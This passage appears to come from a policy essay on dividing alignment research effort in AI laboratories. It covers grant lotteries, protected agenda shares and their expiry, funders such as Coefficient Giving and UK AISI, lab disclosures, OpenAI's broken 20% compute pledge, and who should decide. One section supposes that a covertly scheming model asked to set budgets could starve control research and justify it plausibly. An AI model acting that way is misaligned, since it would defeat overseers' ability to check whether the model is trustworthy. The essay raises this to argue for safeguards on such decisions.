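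Over 50 simulated years, the lottery clearly beat peer review on large grids. In the most realistic version of the simulation, the value of projects changed over time. Repeating a finished project was worth nothing, and a major discovery lowered the value of similar projects and created a new group of valuable projects elsewhere. In that version, the lottery and triage did about as well on large grids as the funder with perfect knowledge. Peer review improved when reviewers could judge more distant projects, but triage still had an edge even when they could judge projects four or five squares away.

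The simulation somewhat favours exploration, because discoveries reduce the value of staying in the same area. Avin averaged only five runs for each rule and warns against basing policy on a single idealised model. The result also applies better to projects than to agendas, since a large grid has at least 10,000 possible projects, comparable to all the proposals one might write in a broad field, whereas a laboratory chooses among a few dozen agendas at most. Everyone in the simulation also learns what a project was worth when it ends, but alignment researchers often can't.

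Several funders have tried partial lotteries. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany has used one since 2017 for "Experiment!", a programme for risky new ideas. A jury screens the proposals, and a draw then selects some of the projects. The foundation's *8 Theses for Introducing a Random Element* says that this spares reviewers from making fine distinctions when competition is intense. The foundation reports that evaluators interviewed grantees, compared approvals before and after the change, and concluded that the procedure suits groundbreaking research particularly well.

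A larger trial began in Britain in 2022, and the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) gives its early results. Fellows of the academy check whether each application for a small research grant meets a quality threshold, and a lottery picks the winners from those that do. Applications rose from about 600 a round to more than 1,100 in the latest round, and about 60% passed the threshold in each.

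Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage received 17% of awards during the British Academy's trial, up from 11% before. Their share of applications also rose by six points, from 13% to 19%, so the increase in awards seems to come from who applied rather than from the draw. The trial had no control group, and it measured the diversity of people and universities, not of research topics. The Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because three years was too short to see what the research produced.

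The rise in applications may be the most useful finding for an outside funder. People working on a neglected agenda might apply to a lottery even if they would expect an ordinary panel to reject them. A laboratory can't expect the same effect from its agents, because they write proposals when told to.

Agents can skew a grant lottery because they can write any number of proposals. If 90 of 100 acceptable proposals are about post-training, a draw that gives each proposal an equal chance will award post-training 90% of the grants on average. The laboratory can avoid this by first drawing an agenda, with equal chances for each, and then drawing a proposal within it. It would also need a fixed list of agendas, since splitting one agenda into three would give it three entries in the first draw.

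Reading all those proposals would also take up reviewers' time. At 15 minutes each, a first look at 600 would take 150 hours. One German funder held the lottery before peer review instead of after it. Luebber, Krach and colleagues, in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, estimate that this reduced costs, and female representation rose. A laboratory that drew 50 of the 600 and spent two hours on each would need 100 hours. Some excellent proposals would go unread, but that matters less when an agent can enter them again next quarter.

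### How to end a protected agenda

One objection to protected shares is that they can keep dead agendas going. A guaranteed budget reduces the pressure to produce results, and few researchers will recommend closing their own agenda. If five agendas each have a protected 5% and four of them are hopeless, the laboratory wastes a fifth of its budget.

A laboratory can limit the waste from protected budget shares by giving each one an expiry date. If a share ends after two years unless someone makes a good case for renewal, a failed agenda with a 5% share costs the laboratory a tenth of one year's budget. Two years is only an example, and an agenda that expects its first results in three years would need longer.

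People from outside an agenda should decide whether to renew it. They need to understand the work, but they shouldn't stand to gain its agents and review hours if it closes, which rules out most people on rival agendas. That may leave very few candidates for a small agenda such as agent foundations, and the laboratory might have to ask mathematicians or philosophers who don't work on alignment.

The reviewers also need criteria, preferably ones that everyone accepted when the share began. The clearest reason to end an agenda is a result that its own researchers said in advance would refute its central assumption. Another is that the agenda received all the agents, computing and review hours it was promised but missed its milestones, and nobody can explain why. The laboratory could also close an agenda if another offers the same protection under the same assumptions, with better methods.

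A laboratory should not end an agenda solely because of a low benchmark score, since the benchmark may not measure what the agenda is trying to do. It also should not end an agenda for a lack of accepted results if the results had not yet been reviewed. If the only qualified reviewer leaves, the laboratory should pause the agenda instead of ending it.

Closing a sound agenda by mistake does less harm if somebody can restart it. Automated researchers have an advantage here because, as Wen and colleagues point out, these systems record every failed attempt by default, while human researchers usually publish only what worked. The August agents also had to describe each method in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it.

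The record of a failed approach should include the reason it failed. In April, approaches based on reinforcement learning mostly failed because the models were too small, and Wen and colleagues think they might work on more capable models. A note reading only "reinforcement learning failed" would discourage people from trying them again. A better note would list the models used, the suspected reason for the failure, and the kind of model that would justify another attempt.

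Before it closes the agenda, the laboratory could test the record by giving the files to five new agents for a day and seeing whether they can reproduce the main result. The test would cost about $2,600 at the April rate. For agent foundations, the agents could probably reproduce the proofs, but someone would still have to remember why the researchers chose those definitions. The laboratory would do well to keep paying that person for a few hours a quarter.

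## Who controls the division of effort, and who should

A budget rule needs somebody with the authority to apply it. In alignment research, managers at AI companies hold most of that authority, while a few charities and public bodies decide much of what happens outside those companies.

### Where researchers work now

Arb Research estimated how many people worked full-time on many of the entries in its 2025 catalogue. The table covers some of the agendas discussed so far and a few related ones.

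| Line of research | Estimated full-time staff | Outputs listed for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment, mostly post-training | Over 500 | 18 |
| Reverse-engineering models (interpretability) | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse coding (interpretability) | 50–100 | 44 |
| Control | 5–50 | 22 |
| Weak-to-strong supervision (scalable oversight) | 2–20 | 4 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | 6 |
| Agent foundations | No estimate | 10 |

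These estimates are very rough. Arb's researchers spent about two hours on each entry, are not specialists in most of them, and call the figure of over 500 right only "in some sense". They also say they mostly capture work that is ready to be written up as a paper, so they probably missed some theory. But the difference between 500 people and three is too large to be explained by any plausible counting error.

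The agendas also have different funders. Arb lists "most of the industry" as the funder of iterative alignment. The learning-theoretic agenda, an attempt at a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, relies on charities and public agencies, including Coefficient Giving and UK AISI. So companies largely determine how much iterative alignment research is done, and outside funders can determine whether a small theoretical agenda exists.

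None of these figures includes AI agents. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff at each of five large developers, but a company could run more alignment agents than it has employees, and its headcount would not show what those agents were working on.

### Outside money

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest outside funder. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Coefficient Giving's main constraint is its staff's time.

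It is hard to tell how much of this goes to alignment. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports about $12 million for technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, or 7% of the wider total. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, an advertisement for trainee grantmakers, puts the technical safety team's 2025 grants at over $150 million. The two figures probably don't cover the same kinds of work, and neither is broken down by agenda.

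The British government's Alignment Project uses an open competition to choose which projects to fund. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a first round with £27 million in funding and more than 800 applications. Assessors judged each application on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. They invited 101 applicants to write full proposals. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed these, and 60 received grants. UK AISI planned to open another round in the summer of 2026, but later said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely that year.

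The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the investor Jaan Tallinn finances, uses a third method. Several recommenders each estimate how much good the next dollar would do at each applicant, and software combines their answers into a set of grants. One enthusiastic recommender can get money to a project the others would have skipped, which should help unpopular agendas. The fund made 89 grants worth about $35 million in 2025, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

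The bulletin's estimates of what each funder will give in 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion, with about 56% coming from Coefficient Giving. These are best guesses, and some of the money is counted twice because funders give to each other. Even so, a few dozen grantmakers at one organisation strongly influence which agendas survive outside the companies.

### What the laboratories disclose

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) lists dated safety goals and the company's progress towards them. It gives no figures for how the company divides its staff, agents or computing among alignment agendas, and it has had no active goal under "Alignment" since 19 October 2026.

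The previous goal, due on 1 October, committed Anthropic to checking its training data against the principles it has published for Claude, using interpretability in its alignment assessments, and testing those assessments thoroughly on deliberately misaligned models (Anthropic, *Previous goals*, 2026). Anthropic reports that it did much of this but tested its assessments less extensively than it had intended. It retired the goal while it reconsiders which goals are most effective for alignment.

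Anthropic sometimes explains a change of priorities. In May it postponed a project on extreme security practices to use the resources for more ordinary security improvements, which it expected to do more good. Outsiders would know much more than they do now if the company published a similar note about alignment, explaining, for example, why it had moved agents from interpretability to post-training. The public roadmap is also redacted, though all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who appoint some of the directors, receive the full version.

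Google DeepMind has published a general account of its approach to safety, and Arb Research lists an automated alignment research team among the company's safety teams. Arb found no public alignment agenda from OpenAI, only one researcher's personal views. There seem to be no public figures on how either company divides people, agents or computing power among its teams.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made a much more specific promise in July 2023, when it announced a "superalignment" team and said it would dedicate to the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was to try to solve the central problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. Its first aim was to build an automated alignment researcher.

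Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team never came close to receiving 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for processors. At the end of 2025, Arb Research found no named successor to the team.

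The promise was also smaller than it sounds, because it covered 20% of the computing capacity OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. Suppose a company has 100 units of capacity when it makes such a pledge, and its capacity triples each year. A team with a fixed 20 units would have 20% of the total in the first year, then 6.7%, 2.2% and 0.7% in the next three. Over the four years, it would get 2% of the company's computing.

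Voluntary commitments may still be useful despite one broken promise. Anthropic finished another roadmap goal almost three months early. The goal was to build an automated system for finding ways around the company's biological weapons safeguards, and to compare its results with those of outsiders competing for rewards. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. But that goal had a clear test, while the alignment goal, which Anthropic retired, was harder to score.

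A pledge to protect an agenda would be easier to enforce if it promised the agenda a set percentage of the compute in use each quarter, named the person responsible for delivering it, and let someone outside the company check that it was delivered.

### Outside evaluators

Companies have recently begun to let outsiders in to check other things. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that evaluators work inside AI companies, and OpenAI promised to do something similar. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Anthropic can't veto what they publish about its risks and practices, but it can require narrow redactions.

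None of the reported terms gives METR a say over how Anthropic divides its research. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists Anthropic's four conditions for evaluators: expertise, independence from the company, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. All four concern judging risks. It also makes sense to keep evaluators out of research planning, because an evaluator that chose the agendas would later have to assess the results of its own choices.

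METR might still be able to report how Anthropic divides its effort. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the grounds for redaction include customer data, information under attorney-client privilege and details of model architecture. The share of agents working on each agenda doesn't obviously fall under any of these. But Anthropic treats information about its computing as commercially sensitive, so it might resist publishing detailed figures.

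Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have also signed an agreement with the White House on independent evaluations. Published accounts do not mention any role for evaluators in deciding what research the companies do.

### Six possible deciders

| Decider | Knowledge | Independence from the laboratory | Likely bias | Access to the best models | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
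| The model | Very broad, but untested on research strategy | None | Whatever its training favoured | Full | The laboratory, if it notices a problem |
| Research leads | The best, including unpublished results | Low | Work that helps the next release | Full | Company executives |
| A committee inside the laboratory | Mostly second-hand | Low to moderate | The company's interests | Through staff | The board |
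| Outside funders | Broad, with few unpublished results | High, unless donors own shares in AI companies | Projects they can assess quickly | Little | Their donors |
| Public institutes | Broad | Moderate | Ministers' priorities | When companies allow it | Government and parliament |
| Independent groups | Deep on their own agendas | High | Their own agendas | Little | Their funders |

These entries are judgements, and individual organisations will differ from them. No candidate is strong on everything, and those that know the most tend to be the least independent.

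### Letting the model decide

Letting the model decide is a serious option and would take little effort. The model can read every result from every agenda, which no person has time to do, and it has no career that depends on any of them. The August 2026 experiments also give some reason to doubt that people would add much, since researchers' ideas didn't improve the agents' scores.

But those ideas addressed a problem somebody had already chosen, and benchmarks soon showed whether each one worked. Deciding how to divide effort between debate and agent foundations is a fuzzy task with no such check, so a model could be bad at it for years before anyone noticed. Resolution, a new non-profit that is investing heavily in automated alignment research, writes that models "certainly do not possess", to the same degree as the best human researchers, the judgement needed to choose the right theorems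 and experiments.

The model also has something like a conflict of interest. A model that covertly pursued its own aims would have a reason to assign very little effort to control research, which is meant to contain such models, and it could probably write a plausible justification for doing so. There is no good evidence that any current model would do this. But a laboratory needs alignment research partly to find out whether its model is trustworthy, and it can't rely on the results if the same model decided which research to do.

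Even an honest model may favour the agendas best covered in its training data. A laboratory could test for this by having the model divide a budget a hundred times, with the agendas in random order and neutral descriptions in place of their names. It could also give the same task to models from other developers. If every company's model gave the most money to that company's own agenda, nobody should treat the answers as impartial advice. Agreement between the models would be harder to interpret, because they were trained on much of the same literature.

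### Research leads and internal committees

Research leads know the most about which work is going well. They see failed experiments that nobody publishes and understand what the company's systems can do. If an agenda produces nothing for a year, they are the most likely to know whether the idea was bad or the agenda never received its computing power. They can also reassign people and agents within a day.

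Their main weakness is that they work for a company that is about to release another model. If that model flatters its users, somebody has to fix it before launch, whereas research on definitions can be postponed. Resolution argues that most safety research at AI companies has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely empirical. Resolution competes with the companies for staff and has an interest in saying this, but its founders include people who have worked on alignment at both OpenAI and DeepMind. The staffing estimates also fit the claim reasonably well.

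Research leads may also have less power than their titles suggest, because they can divide only the computing power that executives give their team. Sutskever was a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and the company had publicly promised computing power to the team he led with Leike. By Leike's account, the team still struggled to get enough.

A committee inside the company could take a longer view than the manager of any one team. Its members could see confidential results without working to that team's deadlines, and they could ask why an agenda had lost its agents. Some bodies that might do this already exist, including OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Safety Advisory Group, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

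But such a committee would depend on the research leads for information. If a lead reports that interpretability has produced nothing useful, a trustee who spends a few days a month on the company can't easily check the claim. The members would also owe their positions to the company or its board. A committee is probably better suited to questioning a few large decisions than to setting every agenda's share.

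### Outside funders

An outside funder doesn't need a product to ship, so it can pay for agendas that no company would. Coefficient Giving chooses among existing projects and, through *Project Tailwind*, is also looking for people to found new safety organisations. One of its teams plans for transformative AI within a few years, while the others hedge across longer timelines.

Funders can also find work that nobody inside a laboratory would have thought of. EA Funds accepts applications from anyone and expects a meaningful share of its best grants to be for projects it wouldn't have known to ask for. This is an advantage over a laboratory whose agents all start from one model's ideas, although applicants can use the same model to write their proposals.

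Funders may scrutinize grants less when they move quickly. Coefficient Giving approved a $10 million grant for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. That speed is impressive if powerful AI is a few years away, and the grant may well be a good one. But a process that requires very few approvals gives people little chance to object that a portfolio has become too narrow.

Outside money may also become less independent. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* predicts that the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, will give about $250 million to AI safety in 2026. Resolution predicts more donations after Anthropic sells shares to the public. Donors whose wealth depends on an AI company could still fund research that is awkward for that company, but they have a financial reason not to.

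The most basic limit on funders is that they control only their own money. A billion dollars in grants gives Coefficient Giving no authority over the agents inside AI companies, which have the best models.

### Public institutes

Everybody is exposed to the risks and governments answer to voters, so a public institute has a claim to decide which no company or charity shares. It can also draw on a wider range of people. The Alignment Project's first round attracted applicants from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and the winners include economists and cognitive scientists.

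UK AISI is also careful about the influence of its own research agenda. The agenda describes some research areas in much more detail than others. UK AISI explains that this mostly reflects what its staff and collaborators have worked on so far and is not a ranking, though applicants might still read it as one.

Public institutes depend on companies in two ways. The first is money. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also back it. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it wants to support ideas that researchers can pursue outside frontier laboratories, and there is no sign that it influenced which projects won. Still, donors might give less in future to a fund that regularly backed research critical of them.

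The second is access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without first giving it to UK AISI for testing, although similar American organisations received it. Anthropic's reasons are unclear, and OpenAI let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release at about the same time. But an institute can't plan a year of automated research around a model it might not receive.

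Governments also change their plans. UK AISI dropped its expected second round within months, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, now leads Resolution along with others from the institute's alignment team. These changes would have disrupted the summer's work on any agenda that relied on that team alone.

### Many independent groups

If nobody knows which agenda is right, several groups with different convictions might do better than one good decision-maker. Each can keep working on its agenda when the others lose interest in it, as stubborn scientists have done.

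Resolution is the most ambitious attempt so far. It plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to give a handful of research directors substantial autonomy over their direction and hiring. It will pursue several theoretical and empirical agendas, any of which could fail. It admits that the pull towards uniformity at AI companies could affect its own work.

Google DeepMind was one of several groups researching sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many separate features, in the hope that people can recognise what each one represents. In March 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than simpler methods on practical tasks, such as detecting harmful requests. The team cut back its research on them and later moved towards lightweight methods for concrete safety problems.

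Sparse coding, the field that includes sparse autoencoders, clearly didn't depend on one team, and other groups continued working on it after DeepMind's announcement. Arb Research's catalogue for 2025 lists 44 outputs in the field, twice as many as for control. Some came out before the announcement, so the total doesn't show how many groups carried on despite it. Anthropic published two large studies that traced the steps of a model's computation with a closely related method, and later released tools so that others could do the same.

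It is too early to say who was right. DeepMind's researchers had evidence for their decision and published it, as research leads should. But if every laboratory had made the same decision that month, nobody would have been left to test whether better versions of the tool worked.

This is an encouraging case, but sparse autoencoders were very popular. An agenda with three researchers has no second group to fall back on.

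The benefit also depends on how independently the groups decide. Suppose five groups each have a 60% chance of dropping a sound agenda. If they decide independently, there is an 8% chance that all five drop it. If there is instead a 30% chance that they all follow the same advice, perhaps from a shared funder or the same AI model, the chance that all five drop it rises to 23%.

Independence also allows hopeless agendas to survive. If each of the five groups has a 30% chance of sticking with a hopeless agenda, there is an 83% chance that at least one of them does. This is tolerable if the group wastes only its own budget, but less so if it also takes up the time of scarce reviewers.

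Resolution shows how hard independence is to achieve. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* names Coefficient Giving as Resolution's only initial funder. The grant guarantees $108 million, and another $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. It includes a small budget for grants to other groups. Resolution hopes to find more funders later, but for now one funder's loss of confidence could affect every agenda in its portfolio.

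Money for agents is less of a problem. At the April experiment's cost of $22 per agent-hour, a quarter of the guaranteed sum would keep about 140 agents running day and night for a year. Resolution is more worried about access to models. It expects companies to withhold some of their best models from general release for long periods, and to share them only with groups that have very good security, if at all. It also warns that its hiring could worsen the shortage of experienced researchers, which would make it harder to have many strong groups.

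### Dividing the authority

Research leads are the best choice to divide most of a laboratory's effort, because they know the work and can correct mistakes quickly. But no single candidate should control the whole division. Other people could hold limited powers over the decisions that leads are most likely to get wrong.

One such power is control over what a protected share of the agents work on. An outside panel would hold this power, while the laboratory ran the agents and provided the systems and security. The laboratory couldn't reassign those agents without the panel's consent. With 10% of the agent time, computing and review hours, the panel could choose three or four neglected agendas, commission a problem statement for each, and appoint reviewers. Members would need access to confidential results, and METR's arrangement suggests that a company can give outsiders this kind of access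 when it wants to.

The laboratory could undo much of the benefit by cutting its own spending on the same agendas. If it already gave them 6% and withdrew this when the panel's 10% began, they would gain only four percentage points. It could also give the panel's projects an older model or put them last in the queue for processors. A contract could rule that out by requiring the same model and priority that the laboratory's own alignment teams get. Spending cuts are harder to prevent, because nobody knows what the laboratory would otherwise have spent.

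Some laboratories would object that the panel knows too little to choose well. They may be right, which is a reason to keep the share small and give it an end date. Deciding who appoints the panel is more awkward. If the company does, it can pick people who agree with it. If a government does, the company may refuse to share confidential work, or ministers may want the agents to work on topics that are in the news.

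A weaker power would be the right to delay closures. Research leads would set all the shares, but an internal committee could make them wait six months before removing the last agents from an agenda, while somebody recorded its findings and looked for another group to take it on. This requires far less expertise than choosing agendas. Leads could get around the rule by leaving one agent on an agenda indefinitely, so it would have to define the minimum effort that counts as keeping an agenda open. It also wouldn't help agendas that the laboratory never started.

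Independent groups could keep their own budgets and receive guaranteed access to the companies' best models. A public institute might negotiate the terms, check each group's security, and divide access among the groups. This would protect agendas from any one laboratory's decisions. Companies could reasonably object that each additional group makes a dangerous model easier to steal or misuse. The groups might also run remote copies of the same few models, so they would need to choose their own problems and keep some people who disagree with the models.

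Models could advise the leads. Before each budget round, models from two developers could write the best case for every agenda and the best objections to it, and the leads would have to answer in writing. This would be cheap and might turn up results that the leads had missed. But busy leads might start to accept the models' recommendations without much thought, in effect delegating the decision to them. Asking only for arguments, not suggested percentages, would make this a little less likely.

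All of these arrangements would work better if laboratories published how they divide their effort. A quarterly table with each agenda's percentage of agent time, computing and review hours would be enough to show whether a protected share existed in practice. Percentages would also reveal less about a company's computing than totals would. Publishing the table would take little work, and a company could start without waiting for a law or an agreement with its rivals.

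The company would choose the labels, though, and could count work on a product's refusals, for example, as scalable oversight. An embedded evaluator could check the labels by drawing a random sample of projects, reading what the agents were trying to achieve, and sorting the projects without seeing how the company had labeled them.
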